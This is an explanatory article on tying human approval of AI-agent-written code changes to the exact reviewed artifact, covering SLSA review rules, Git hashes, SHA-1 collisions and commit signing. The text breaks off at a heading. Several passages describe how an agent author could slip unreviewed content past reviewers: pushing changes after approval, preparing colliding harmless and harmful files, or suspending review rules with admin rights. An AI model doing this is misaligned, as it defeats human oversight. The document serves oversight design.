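# Tying Human Approval to the Exact Artifact Reviewed in AI Oversight

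## What an approval must cover when an AI wrote the change

In code review, a second person reads a change to a program before it takes effect. Software teams use it to catch mistakes and to stop any one developer from altering a product alone. When the author is an AI agent, a language model that can edit files, run commands and submit work by itself, the review may also be the only point at which a human decides whether the work goes further. The same is true when an agent proposes a single action, such as making a payment or deleting a database, and waits for approval.

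Human approval of an AI-written change offers protection only if what later runs is what the person inspected. Hours or weeks can pass between the inspection and the run, and several machines handle the work in the meantime. Published systems therefore tie the approval to one exact artifact (a source tree, a built program, a set of model weights or one fully specified action) and reject everything else.

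Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), is an industry-consensus set of guidelines for protecting software on its way from author to user. A short clause in it addresses how much the tie between an approval and an artifact must cover. The clause is recent, since SLSA (2025) added a track on writing, reviewing and managing source code only in version 1.2, released in November 2025.

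### Hashes, signatures, diffs and forges

A content hash, or digest, is a short, fixed-length value computed from data. In practice, changing even one bit of the data changes the hash. An approval that quotes a file's hash therefore identifies that file's exact content, regardless of the file's name or location. This works only if nobody can construct two different files with the same hash (a collision), so version 1.0 of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* calls for hash functions with strong collision resistance, such as SHA-256.

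A digital signature links a person to the content. The US Food and Drug Administration's rules for electronic records define it as an electronic signature that lets others verify who signed and that the data is intact (FDA, 2024). Usually, the signer's software calculates the signature from the data's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if the data has changed since it was signed.

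Git, the version control system used in most of the examples that follow, hashes the state of all files in a project into a tree. A commit points to one tree and records its parent commits, an author, a date and a message. A branch is a movable label that points to the latest commit in a line of work. A forge is a service such as GitHub, GitLab or Gerrit that hosts the code, collects reviews and performs merges. SLSA's *Source*, the part of the standard that covers source code, calls this a "source control system". Reviewers on a forge usually read a diff, which shows what changes between two versions, and seldom read the whole tree.

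Security engineers speak of the gap between time of check and time of use. A system checks a condition and acts on it later, when the condition may no longer hold. With an approval, the check is a human reading a diff, and the uses are the merge, the build and the run. Each use needs an enforcement point, a component that compares the stored approval with the current artifact and permits or refuses the next step.

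### One change from proposal to execution

Suppose a project's main branch holds a tree, T0. An AI agent proposes a change that would turn T0 into T1. A person reads the diff and approves T1. Then a push (an upload of new commits) to the agent's branch produces T2, which nobody has reviewed.

The agent commits to a branch in its own workspace and opens a pull request, which asks the project to merge that branch into main. It attaches a description and perhaps a test report. The description can already differ from the change at this stage. It is not part of the committed tree, T1, so no hash of T1 covers it, and a person who approves based on the description has approved a text about T1 rather than T1 itself.

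The forge then renders the stored data on the reviewer's screen. SLSA requires a forge to show text changes in human-readable form but only recommends doing the same for images, compiled programs and other non-text files, so a reviewer can approve a hash without having properly seen the content it identifies.

The reviewer clicks the same button either way, but what they approve depends on what the forge attaches the approval to. SLSA distinguishes a source revision, which is an immutable snapshot with its own identifier, from a named reference such as a branch, which can move. The approval covers T1 if the forge records it against the revision, but if the forge records it against the pull request or the branch, it covers whatever that name points to, which is T2 after the later push.

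Merging can produce a tree that nobody reviewed, even when no one is at fault. If colleagues merge other changes into main during the review, main no longer holds T0, and the merge applies the agent's change to a newer tree. The result is neither T1 nor T2. SLSA gives an extreme example in which 60 merges an hour leave the tip of the main branch unchanged for only about one minute, too short for anyone to review against it. Large organisations therefore collect approved changes on a buffer branch, or merge train, and merge the whole train later. Each change then has two revision identifiers, one for the version that people reviewed and one that the train creates, and no human or automatic reviewer can approve the train's version in advance. At a minimum, the forge must issue an attestation (a signed statement that names an artifact by its hash) that the merged result equals the approved changes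 applied in sequence, with nothing added or removed. This is a sensible substitute, but it relies less on human review and more on the forge computing the result correctly.

The branch's commit history is a less obvious problem. In many organisations, reviewers look only at the net difference between a branch and main, but an ordinary merge also brings in every intermediate commit, reviewed or not. SLSA describes an optional control that squashes the reviewed difference into one new commit, so that the merge adds nothing else to the protected branch's history.

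After the merge, a build system fetches the source and compiles it into the program that machines will run. The program's hash has no visible relation to the hash of T1, so the two have to be connected by provenance, an attestation of how an artifact was made, from which source, by which system and with which settings. SLSA lists several ways a build can depart from the approved source: it may start from a different repository or branch, or from a copy that someone altered after download; it may run with unofficial steps or settings; or another build on the same machine may interfere with it. A verifier catches the wrong source or settings by comparing the provenance with expected values. Preventing interference depends on isolation inside the build platform, which a downstream verifier has to take on trust.

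Someone may replace the finished package in the registry or on the way to the user, so the hash in the provenance must match the package that arrived. A consumer can also receive a genuine package that is not the one they requested, so SLSA has the verifier compare the package's attestation with both what the consumer requested and what they received. The standard does not cover how the consumer then configures and uses the software.

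An agent's single action doesn't go through a build or packaging step, but the command, or the data it refers to, may still change between the person's approval and the execution.

### SLSA's clause on two-party review

The highest of SLSA's four source levels requires two-party review, meaning that two or more trusted persons must agree to every change on a protected branch before it goes in. Three named requirements qualify what their agreement covers, and they are useful for judging any scheme that ties approvals to content.

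"Final revision approved" means that the rule applies to the revision finally submitted, so changes made to the proposal during review need review too. An approval of T1 therefore does not authorize merging T2 into main. The clause requires review of the new changes but does not specify whether earlier approvals lapse. SLSA's accompanying threat analysis goes further and has the forge invalidate approvals whenever the proposed change is modified. An earlier draft of SLSA described the same safeguard but did not require it, on the grounds that it would reduce productivity too much. A since superseded edition of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* still listed accepting the risk among a producer's options.

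Under "context-specific approvals", an approval holds for one context, such as a particular repository and branch. Even fully approved content needs another review when it moves to a different context. A content hash alone cannot meet this requirement, because T1 has the same hash in an experimental fork as in the product that customers run. An approval must therefore include the destination as well as the hash. SLSA lets each project decide exactly what "context" means and allows well-understood automatic merges, such as the creation of a release branch.

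"Informed review" requires the forge to show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would produce. Of the requirements, this is the furthest from what a hash can check. It binds only the forge, so it does not ensure that reviewers read or understand the diff. SLSA lists reviewers who approve without looking, and harmful changes that look harmless, as threats it does not currently address.

SLSA defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes". Automation has a separate role, the trusted robot, which an organisation authorises to act in explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and codebase nobody can influence unilaterally. SLSA requires either that the uploader and reviewer be two different trusted persons or that two different reviewers both be trusted persons. An AI agent is not a trusted person, so a change it uploads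 itself needs two human reviewers. The single approval in the T0 and T1 example would meet Level 4 only if another trusted person had submitted the agent's work as their own, and the clause does not specify how much of it that person must have read.

These definitions reveal a problem with a common arrangement in which a developer instructs an agent, the agent opens a pull request from its own account, and the same developer approves it. The forge records two accounts, but one person is acting through both. SLSA treats a person who controls both a robot's account and a personal one as a single actor who can approve their own changes. It suggests either barring robot accounts from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviews when they do.

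Under SLSA, an organisation may grant a trusted robot a perpetual exception to a policy, so that its changes merge without two-party review. SLSA's examples are bots that migrate code between repositories and Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside packages a project relies on. These are narrow programs with predictable output. It is hard to see how a general coding agent that takes instructions from whoever opens a session could satisfy the condition on unilateral influence.

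### Older rules of the same shape

None of this began with AI. Lawmakers have required ties between consent and content for decades, mostly for money and for medical records.

The closest parallel is dynamic linking, a European rule on the codes customers use to confirm electronic payments. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee, the code the provider accepts must correspond to both, and a change to either invalidates it. The provider must also protect the authenticity and integrity of the information displayed to the payer throughout the process. In substance, these requirements combine final-revision approval with much of informed review.

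Unlike approval of a code change, dynamic linking binds only two fields, the amount and the payee. For a batch of payments, the authentication code need only be specific to the total and the specified payees, so, as that provision is worded, the code would remain valid if the same total were split differently among the same payees. The regulation also does not specify what identifies a payee; the European Banking Authority (EBA) has pointed out that an account number (IBAN) is one possibility. This is workable for payments because so few facts about a payment matter. In a source tree, any line in any file may do harm, so the approval has to bind the whole tree. The payment rules themselves are under revision, and *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on their replacement on 29 October 2026.

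European law on electronic signatures requires less. Under Article 26 of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, an advanced electronic signature must be linked to the signed data so that any later change is detectable. Detection is weaker than invalidation, because the signature check would catch T2 only if somebody ran it before the merge. The same article requires that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, keep the means of signing under their sole control, which matters a good deal when an AI agent works on the signatory's behalf.

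The American rule dates from 1997 and covers records that companies keep or submit under FDA requirements. Section 11.70 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires signatures to be linked to their records so that nobody can cut out, copy or otherwise transfer a signature to falsify a record "by ordinary means". This is meant to stop someone from moving a genuine signature to the wrong document, such as attaching an approval of T1 to T2. The phrase "by ordinary means" sets a lower bar than cryptography does. Another section of the same rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Signature manifestations* as it stood in June 2026, requires every signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. A bare cryptographic signature does not include that meaning, so a signature on the hash of T1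 could come from its author, its approver or a clerk who archived it.

### What the AI author can reach, and what must be trusted

The strength of any of these ties depends on what the author can tamper with. This section assumes an AI author that can write anything in its workspace, branch and descriptions, and perhaps in its test output, but cannot touch the reviewer's device or keys. The author's motives do not matter, because the forge receives the same push of T2 whether the agent is fixing a typing error or trying to slip something past the reviewer. The closest match in SLSA's threat model is an adversary who has no special administrator privileges and works through the project's official process.

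Everything that such an author can write counts as a claim to check. That includes a test report from the agent's own workspace, and for this reason SLSA recommends running automatic tests in a trustworthy environment. What remains has to be trusted:

| Part | What the approval relies on it for |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's device and keys | Shows the forge's page unaltered; lets nobody else approve in the reviewer's name |
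| Forge, display | Computes the diff from the stored trees and renders it faithfully |
| Forge, control plane | Identifies users, stores approvals, applies the review rule and merges only what the rule permits |
| Build platform | Builds from the stated source and signs accurate provenance with a key that no build job can reach |
| Later enforcement points | Compare hashes and provenance with a stored list of what to accept |

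The list of systems that must be trusted is long. SLSA's guiding principles accept that some trusted platforms are unavoidable and recommend having few of them, securing those manually, and automatically verifying the many artifacts they produce. End-to-end signing can shorten the list, because a user who checks a package's signature no longer has to trust the servers that delivered it.

The rules need protection as well as the code. If the agent may edit the file that lists acceptable sources, it can change what the enforcement point accepts, so SLSA's version 1.0 threat analysis requires authorisation, such as two-party review, for changes to that list. The rules must also stay switched on. SLSA tracks the continuity of each control from a starting revision, and any revision that enters a branch while the control is off resets the count. This assumes that the agent has no administrator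 rights over the repository. An agent with those rights could suspend the review rule, merge T2 and restore the rule afterwards. For that case, SLSA advises consumers to reject a forge's claims unless they trust its controls on administrators.

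## How a content hash names exactly one version

An approval of T1 is only as reliable as the name it uses for T1. Git offers several kinds of names, and some still apply after the content has changed. Knowing how Git computes its hashes helps identify which ones.

### From file to commit

Git is a content-addressed store. When someone stores data, Git returns a key computed from that data, which they can use to retrieve it. *Pro Git*, a free book on Git's website, shows the calculation with real values.

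Git first stores the content of each file as a blob. It puts a short header (the word "blob", a space, the content's length in bytes and a zero byte) in front of the content and hashes the result. The book uses SHA-1, Git's original hash function, which produces a 160-bit hash, written as 40 hexadecimal characters. A file containing the line "version 1" gets the hash 83baae61804e65cc73a7201a7252750c76066a30. Changing one character, so that the line reads "version 2", gives 1f7a7a472abf3dd9643fd615f6da379c4acb3e3a, which has no visible resemblance to the first hash.

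Filenames are stored in trees, not blobs. Each tree corresponds to a directory and has one entry per item, with the item's name, its mode and the hash of its blob or subdirectory. The mode shows, for instance, whether a file is executable. Renaming a file or making it executable therefore changes the tree's hash but not the blob's. This matters for approval because either change can affect what runs.

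A commit is a short text, which Git hashes in the same way. It includes timestamps as well as names for the author and committer. With H for the hash function, the whole scheme is:

```
blob hash   = H("blob"   header + file content)
tree hash   = H("tree"   header + mode, name and hash of every entry)
commit hash = H("commit" header + tree hash + parent hashes
                + author + committer + message)
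```

Because each level contains the hashes of the level below, a small edit at the bottom changes every hash above it. One sample project in the book has a README (a906cb…), a Rakefile (8f9413…) and a directory called lib (99f1a6…), which holds a single file, simplegit.rb (47c634…). If someone changes one character in simplegit.rb, its blob gets a new hash. The tree for lib contains that hash, so its own hash changes, followed by those of the top-level tree and the commit. Each later commit built on it contains its parent's hash, so those commits' hashes change too. The README and the Rakefile keep the same hashes.

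Scott Chacon (2026) points out in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake* that hashing the latest commit in effect hashes all the files, trees and commits before it, potentially millions of them. Anyone who has the right commit hash can therefore download the project from a server they don't trust, recompute the hashes and notice a substitution.

Identical content also gets the same hash. The book's third tree contains its first tree as a subdirectory named "bak", and the entry for that subdirectory has the first tree's hash, d8329f…. Someone who reviewed the first tree can tell from that hash alone that "bak" holds the same files. The hash doesn't show whether those files are safe in their new place, which is why SLSA ties an approval to a context.

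Commit hashes are less repeatable than the other two kinds. "Version 1" has the same blob hash on every computer, but the book notes that readers' commit hashes will differ from the printed ones because their names and commit times differ.

### Five names an approval could use

An approval could identify a change by branch or tag name, commit hash, tree hash, patch ID or the diff itself. (A tag is a label like a branch, but it usually marks a release and is meant to stay where it is.) The events that commonly follow an approval affect each of these differently. In a rebase, for example, Git replays the proposed commits on top of a newer version of main. The table treats the agent's proposal as one change, from main to the tip of the agent's branch, and assumes text files.

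| Identifier | Extra edit | Reworded message | Rebase | Whitespace edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch or tag name | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Commit hash | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Tree hash | Changes | Same | Usually changes, because main's other files have changed | Changes |
| Patch ID | Changes | Same | Same, unless lines shown in the diff have changed | By default, same if only the spacing within already changed lines differs |
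| Diff | Changes | Same | May change, for example in its line numbers | Changes, unless the display hides whitespace |

The branch name is the worst choice, since it never changes and so fits both T1 and T2. The commit hash is the strictest, because it covers the files, the message and the whole history behind them, including the intermediate commits that reviewers often skip. The drawback is that correcting a spelling mistake in the message produces a new hash, so an approval tied to the old one no longer matches, even though every file is the same.

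Some approval records use a tree hash because it covers only the files, so it doesn't change when a commit message is reworded or commits are squashed. *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the preview of Git 2.98, released around the start of December 2026, includes `git history squash`, which combines a range of commits into one and replays any later commits on top. All the rewritten commits get new hashes, but the final files, and therefore the final tree hash, can stay the same.

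Unlike the other identifiers, a patch ID identifies a change rather than its result. Git's manual defines it as a sum of SHA-1 hashes of the file diffs, with line numbers ignored. It therefore usually stays the same when unrelated edits move the changed lines up or down a file, and some forges rely on that to keep approvals after a rebase. The manual describes its main use as finding likely duplicate commits, and calls two patches with the same ID "almost guaranteed to be the same thing". That is enough for tidying up a project's history, but too weak for approvals when the author might want a different patch to pass as the same one.

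By default, the patch ID ignores whitespace. In Python, indentation decides which statements belong to a condition, so moving a newly added line a few spaces to the left can make it run unconditionally without changing the patch ID. The `--verbatim` option includes whitespace in the calculation, but the same patch applied to two different versions of main still has the same patch ID, even though the resulting programs are different.

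A diff has that weakness too, and it doesn't uniquely name the change, because Git can list the files in different orders when comparing the same two trees. Git's manual describes a "stable" patch ID that stays the same when only the order differs. To work out later which diff a reviewer saw, one would need the hashes of both T0 and T1 and the display settings.

### Why collisions matter when the author prepares the content

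No fixed-length hash can be strictly unique. SHA-1 has 2^160 possible outputs, and the number of possible files is unlimited, so some different files must share a hash. The difficulty of finding such files protects an approval, and that difficulty depends on how much the attacker gets to choose.

In a second-preimage attack, the attacker starts with an existing file and looks for a different file with the same hash. If the hash is n bits long and the hash function has no weakness, each attempt has a 1 in 2^n chance of succeeding, so the search takes about 2^n attempts.

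In a collision attack, the attacker can use any two files with the same hash. After k attempts there are about k²/2 pairs to compare, and each pair matches with a probability of 1 in 2^n. A match becomes likely after roughly 2^(n/2) attempts, far fewer than a second preimage requires. The birthday problem uses the same calculation. For SHA-1, a generic attack takes about 2^80 attempts to find a collision and 2^160 to find a second preimage. For SHA-256, it takes about 2^128 and 2^256.

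Accidental collisions are still not a concern. Chacon calculates that a single project would need about 1.4 × 10^24 random files before two of them had the same SHA-1 hash by chance, and knows of no such case in Git's history.

The risk of a deliberate collision depends on who wrote the content. An outsider who wants to replace a colleague's approved file has to find a second preimage, which is a different file that matches the hash already fixed. An author can prepare two files with the same hash, one harmless and one harmful, submit the harmless one for review, and switch them later. Chacon describes this attack and adds that a signature made over the harmless file would appear to cover the harmful one.

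An AI agent whose work is under review is always the author, so it chooses every byte that the reviewer's approval will name. The relevant measure for approvals is therefore how much computation it takes to find a collision, and SHA-1 has failed by that measure.

### SHA-1 in Git, and the slow move to SHA-256

Git's *Upcoming breaking changes*, the project's list of planned incompatible changes, describes the attacks on SHA-1. In 2017, the SHAttered attack produced two valid PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash in about 2^63 operations, roughly 130,000 times fewer than the 2^80 that a generic attack needs. In a more flexible kind of collision, the attacker picks two different beginnings and then computes endings that make the hashes match. The list says this took 2^68 operations in 2019 and 2^63 in 2020, when the Shambles attack appeared. Chacon estimates that it now costs a few tens of thousands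 of dollars.

All of these are collision attacks. The newest result against SHA-1 in Chacon's account, written in October 2026, is the one from 2020. Chacon attributes the attacks to the simple, linear way SHA-1 expands each block of input before mixing it, a property SHA-256 does not have.

Using such a collision against a Git project takes more work. Git hashes a header along with the content, so the two PDFs from 2017 have the same hash as plain files but different hashes as Git blobs, and an attacker would have to compute a new collision with the header included. The computed part of a colliding file also looks like random noise, which would stand out in source code but much less in an image or a compiled program. SLSA does not require a forge to display those kinds of files in readable form.

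Since 2017, Git's standard SHA-1 code has also included collision detection, which checks each file for traces of known attack techniques and makes Git reject any file that has them. Detection works with only one of the two colliding files, so it can stop the harmless-looking one before anyone reviews it. The project still maintains this code, and a recent version of Git for Windows offers two faster implementations as options, according to Nesbitt. The protection covers only known attacks, and Git's developers expect researchers to find more.

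The long-term answer from Git's developers is to change the hash function. Git 3.0 will use SHA-256 by default for new repositories. It had not been released at the start of December 2026, when the release notes for the 2.98 preview described 2.98 as the third-from-last release before 3.0.

Git can already create SHA-256 repositories, and the switch only makes them the default. In *When should we release Git 3.0?*, brian m. carlson (2025) explained that the new default does not affect existing repositories. A clone, or full copy, keeps the hash function of the original, and the project has no plan to drop SHA-1. Most established codebases will probably keep naming their commits with SHA-1 for years, so approvals that quote those commits will also rely on SHA-1.

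Forges are the main obstacle for new projects. Git's developers will make the change only if popular libraries, applications and forges can handle SHA-256. Blau (2025) expected forges to have a lot to do beyond swapping the hash function. Software that lets SHA-1 and SHA-256 repositories work together was also far from ready. LWN, a Linux and free software news site, reported that carlson, who has done nearly all of this work, estimated it would need 200 to 400 patches, of which about 100 were done in autumn 2025.

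Each forge's progress on SHA-256 is harder to establish. LWN also reported carlson's remark that some were further along than others. DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the Horizon*, an undated guide from a company that sells deployment software, says the timing of Git 3.0 depends largely on how quickly platforms such as GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket adopt SHA-256. The guide deserves some caution because it also says SHA-256 is already the default for new repositories, which contradicts Git's own plans.

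Chacon opposes the new default and expects it to waste a great deal of everyone's time for almost no practical benefit. That view is defensible for ordinary projects, where people mostly trust the authors and nobody has shown a working attack on a repository. It is less convincing when the reviewer is supposed to be checking the author, because approval with SHA-1 depends on the detection code recognising whatever collision technique the author used, whereas producing a collision with SHA-256 is infeasible.

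### What the hash leaves out

Even with a perfect hash function, a tree hash covers only what Git stores in the tree, and a working program usually needs much more.

Most programs rely on packages written by others. The source tree often contains only a list of their names and acceptable versions, and a tool downloads the packages when it builds the program. If the list accepts any version from 2.0 upwards, two builds of the same approved tree can contain different code.

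Submodules, which place one Git repository inside another, are better protected. The outer tree records the exact commit of the inner repository, which fixes the version. But the files are stored elsewhere, and a reviewer who opens the outer diff may see only that one commit hash has replaced another.

Git LFS, a common extension for storing large files, puts a small text file in the tree with the large file's SHA-256 hash and size, and keeps the content on a separate server. The approval covers that content only if the program that downloads it checks it against the recorded hash.

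Build settings are often outside the tree. They include the compiler version, variables set on the build machine, and passwords and options entered on the build service's website. The same source can give a different program when any of them changes.

Agents' workspaces add a recent variation on this. Nesbitt describes Clove, a tool that gives each coding agent its own working copy of a project, including installed dependencies and local files such as `.env`, which often holds settings and passwords. According to Clove's author, this cut setup on one large project from more than a minute to about a second. But Git normally tracks neither the installed packages nor the `.env` file, so when an agent reports that its tests passed, it ran them on the tree plus files that the tree's hash does not cover.

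### Pinning dependencies by digest

The usual remedy for outside code is pinning, which means writing a dependency's content hash into the source tree in place of a movable name. Many package managers can generate a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package and, in many formats, its hash. Developers can request a container image, which bundles a program with the system files it needs, by its SHA-256 digest instead of a tag such as "latest". A GitHub build script can refer to a shared component by its full commit hash instead of a version tag.

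Because the pin is part of the tree, the tree's hash also covers the dependency, even though the dependency's files are stored elsewhere. If an agent changes the pin after the review, the tree hash changes and the approval no longer matches. If the supplier changes the files that the name points to, either the download fails the hash check or the build keeps using the old version.

Whoever controls a component's repository can usually move its version tags to a different commit. In March 2025, someone redirected the version tags of changed-files, a widely used component for GitHub build scripts, to a malicious commit (CVE-2025-30066). This put projects that referred to the component by tag at risk, but not those pinned to the hash of an earlier commit.

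A pinned dependency gets no security fixes until someone updates the pin, so projects often leave the updating to bots such as Dependabot. Every update is a new change to approve, and its diff may show only one hash replacing another. The reviewer can confirm that the new hash belongs to the intended release, but learns nothing about the code without opening the dependency.

A pin may also cover only the first level of dependencies. A component pinned by its commit hash can contain a script that downloads something else by tag each time it runs. The hash covers the download instruction, but not whatever the tag points to that day.

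## What a signed commit proves and what it does not

The hash of T1 identifies a set of files, but not who made them or agreed to them. Git's built-in way to connect a person with a version is the signed commit. GitHub and GitLab put a "Verified" label next to commits whose signatures they can check. The label means only that the signature passed this check, though it is easy to mistake for a mark of approval.

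### What the signature covers

A developer signs a commit with `git commit -S` or by setting Git to sign every commit. Git assembles the usual text of the commit, from the tree hash to the message, and passes it to a program that signs it with the developer's private key. Git then adds the signature to the commit as an extra field and computes the commit hash, so the hash covers the signature too.

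The signed text identifies the project's files only by their tree hash, so signing with SHA-256 doesn't make up for the weakness of SHA-1 in a SHA-1 repository. Git computes the commit hash after adding the signature, so nobody can add a signature to an existing commit without changing its hash. A reviewer who wants to sign for the agent's T1 has to replace the agent's commit or sign something that refers to it, such as a merge commit or a tag.

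### Which keys count

Git has no rules about whose keys to accept. Walfield (2026) explained in *Sequoia git*, a talk at the free-software conference FOSDEM, that Git records whatever author name and email address the committer has configured, and that anyone can generate a key labelled with someone else's name. A valid signature from an unknown key therefore shows only that the commit has not changed since the key's holder signed it. To establish who signed it, the verifier has to get the right public key some other way, for example from the developer in person or from a list that someone trustworthy maintains.

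Forges fill this gap with their own account records. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes three kinds of signature:

| Signature | Where the key comes from | What GitHub checks it against | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | The developer generates it | Public keys on the developer's account | Keys can expire, and owners can revoke them |
| SSH | The developer generates it, often for logging in | Public keys on the developer's account | Not built into the key |
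| S/MIME | The developer's organisation issues an X.509 certificate | The list of certificate authorities that Mozilla's browsers use | Certificates expire |

GitLab also requires the committer's email address to match a verified address on the account, according to its *Sign commits and tags with SSH keys*. Someone who checks SSH signatures on their own computer has to supply the list of keys, in what Git calls an allowed-signers file. *GitHub Commit Autopsy* contrasts the label on the website, which relies on GitHub's key management, with a local check, which relies on keys that the verifier chose.

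Once GitHub has verified a commit, it also keeps the commit marked "Verified" permanently in that repository and all its forks, even if the key's owner later revokes the key or leaves the organisation. This keeps old history readable, but revoking a misused key does not remove the label from commits the key has already signed. The stored record includes the time of the check, which an investigator can compare with the time the key was compromised.

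### Keys that last ten minutes

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, tries to avoid long-lived keys. With its tool gitsign, running `git commit` opens a browser window where the developer logs in through a provider such as GitHub or Google. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that links a temporary key to the developer's identity. Gitsign signs the commit with that key and records the signature in Rekor, a public log.

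The certificate soon expires. In an example from Sigstore's *Gitsign*, one for billy@chainguard.dev was valid from 21:00:13 to 21:10:13 on 13 January 2023. Anyone checking the commit years later uses the log entry to confirm that it was signed within those ten minutes. GitHub doesn't do this check, and Sigstore's authority isn't on its list of trusted authorities, so Sigstore warns that GitHub shows commits signed with gitsign as unverified.

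The verifier specifies which email address and login provider to expect instead of collecting public keys. Git's own command, `git verify-commit`, confirms that the signature is intact and appears in the log, but it doesn't check the signer against the expected identity, so a signature from a stranger with a Google account would also pass. Sigstore recommends `gitsign verify`, which makes that check.

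Gitsign leaves no lasting key on disk for an agent to copy. However, an optional cache keeps the temporary key in memory so that the developer needs to log in only once every ten minutes. Any program that can reach the cache during that time could presumably get a signature without another login.

### Signed, written, approved

Three statements about a commit often get mixed up.

A commit's signature directly supports only the claim that a particular key signed it. It does not show whether a person, a script or an agent used the key.

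A signature alone doesn't prove that the named person wrote the commit. That conclusion also assumes that only they can use the key and that they sign only their own work. The second assumption can fail, because a committer often signs a colleague's change, and Git records author and committer separately. If the author has turned on GitHub's "vigilant mode" and someone else signed as committer, GitHub labels the commit "Partially verified", because the signature doesn't guarantee the author's consent.

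A commit signature is not evidence that the signer reviewed and approved the commit. A commit has no field for the meaning of a signature, whereas the FDA's rules for electronic records require signed records to state it. An agent or developer also normally signs a commit when making it, before anybody reviews it. If the agent in the running example has its own key, it signs T1, the reviewer approves T1, and the agent then signs T2. Both commits are "Verified", so an enforcement point that checks only for a valid signature would accept either.

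### What merging does to signatures

A commit's signature covers its tree hash, parent hashes and message, so rewriting the commit invalidates the signature. The merge button the reviewer presses therefore determines whether the agent's signature reaches the main branch.

An ordinary merge keeps the agent's commits and their signatures and adds a merge commit. A squash discards the agent's commits and signatures and creates one new commit. GitHub uses its own key to sign commits that people make through its website. "Rebase and merge" is the worst option for signatures because GitHub creates modified copies of the commits and leaves them unsigned, since it does not have the committer's private key and does not consider itself the real creator. GitHub suggests rebasing locally and pushing the result. Walfield reports that GitHub also destroys signatures in a fast-forward, where main could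 move to the newest commit without rewriting anything, so projects that rely on signatures need a separate tool for that step.

GitHub's own signature shows that GitHub made the commit, presumably at the request of a logged-in user. It does not independently show that GitHub carried out the request correctly. In *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025) make the broader criticism that users have to trust forges without a way to verify them.

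According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, administrators can require signed commits on a branch, and GitHub then refuses pushes that contain unsigned or unverifiable commits but accepts partially verified ones. When somebody updates the branch, GitHub checks every commit in the update, including any that are already on other branches. When somebody creates a branch, GitHub's newer rulesets check only commits that no other branch contains, and the older branch protection rules check none unless the project also restricts who may create matching branches.

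As documented, the rule has no list of acceptable signers, so it would accept T2 with the agent's valid signature. It also interferes with squashing, which SLSA suggests as a way to keep unreviewed intermediate commits out of main. On a branch that requires signatures, only the author of a pull request can squash and merge it on GitHub. If the agent opened the pull request, the human reviewer would have to squash the commits on their own computer.

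### Signing a change that the server makes

When reviewers merge in a browser, the hosting server creates the commit. Afzali, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2018), in *le-git-imate*, found that an average of 24.4% of commits in the 50 most-starred GitHub projects came from the web interface. A malicious or compromised server could create a commit that differs from what the user requested. GitHub began signing web commits in October 2017, but Afzali and colleagues argue that this gives only a false sense of security, because the server that might alter the commit also holds the signing key.

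Git's default merge is deterministic, so anyone with the two parent commits can check a merge without new tools by repeating it and comparing the trees. This check fails if the server merged the wrong parents or used a different merge strategy, and it does not help with ordinary edits.

Le-git-imate is a Chrome extension that has the user sign a description of the expected commit before the server makes it:

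1. The extension reads the details of the edit or merge from the GitHub page, including the branches and parent commits.
2. It computes the tree hash that the new commit should have. For an edit, it downloads only the trees for the affected directories and recalculates the hashes up to the top. For a merge, it runs its own JavaScript version of Git's merge procedure.
3. It shows the user a verification record in a separate window. The record contains the expected tree hash, parent hashes, author, committer and original message, as well as the merge strategy if there is one.
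4. After the user confirms, it puts the signed record into the commit message, one part of the commit that users can write themselves.
5. Anyone who later downloads the repository can compare the record with the commit the server actually made.

The record leaves out the commit's time because the server sets it and the user can't predict it, so the record is not a normal Git signature. *Towards adding verifiability to web-based Git repositories* describes a later version that uses Git's standard signing, so ordinary Git tools can verify the result.

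Signing the resulting tree with the reviewer's own key is a good defense against a dishonest merge, because the forge can no longer substitute another tree unnoticed. Afzali and colleagues warn that a misleading page can still get a user to sign the wrong data, so the extension compares the page with what GitHub's API returns and asks the user to check the record. Few people can tell much from a tree hash, though. The threat model also covers the server rather than the author of the change, so if the reviewer merges a harmful change that the agent wrote, the record will still be valid.

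### How coding agents sign their commits

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works in the background on GitHub's servers, has its own identity. In November 2025 it could not sign commits, so repositories that required signatures automatically disabled it. The workaround in GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) was to exempt the agent from the signature rule while keeping the rule for humans. The agent no longer needs this exemption. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced in April that the agent now signs every commit, and that the "Verified" label gives confidence that the agent made it.

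According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), the agent's commits list Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as the co-author. This co-author requested the work but may not have written or read any of it. The commit message also contains a permanent link to the agent's session log, which can help a reviewer understand why the agent made a change.

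Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run on the developer's own computer. There it uses the local Git program and respects the developer's Git configuration, according to DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control*. If that configuration makes Git sign every commit and the key is available, a commit that Claude wrote will have the developer's name and valid signature.

By default, Claude Code adds a "Co-Authored-By" line naming the Claude model to the commit message, but Anthropic lets users change or remove it. OpenAI's Codex CLI has a similar setting. An example in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) turns the line on for automated pipelines and off for exploratory work. The line is ordinary text. The commit's signature makes any later deletion detectable, but whoever configures the agent decides whether to include the line, so its absence is no evidence that a human wrote the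 code.

Claude can also work inside GitHub's automation service, as Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes. There it acts through a GitHub App, a separate account for software, and its commits are unsigned by default. A project can have them signed through GitHub's programming interface or give the workflow an SSH key to sign with. If the project uses the interface, GitHub vouches for the app's identity, provided the request doesn't set its own author or committer details. An SSH key is more flexible, but anyone who sees its signatures has to know that the key belongs to an automated workflow and not to the colleague who created it.

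### Keeping a human's key away from the agent

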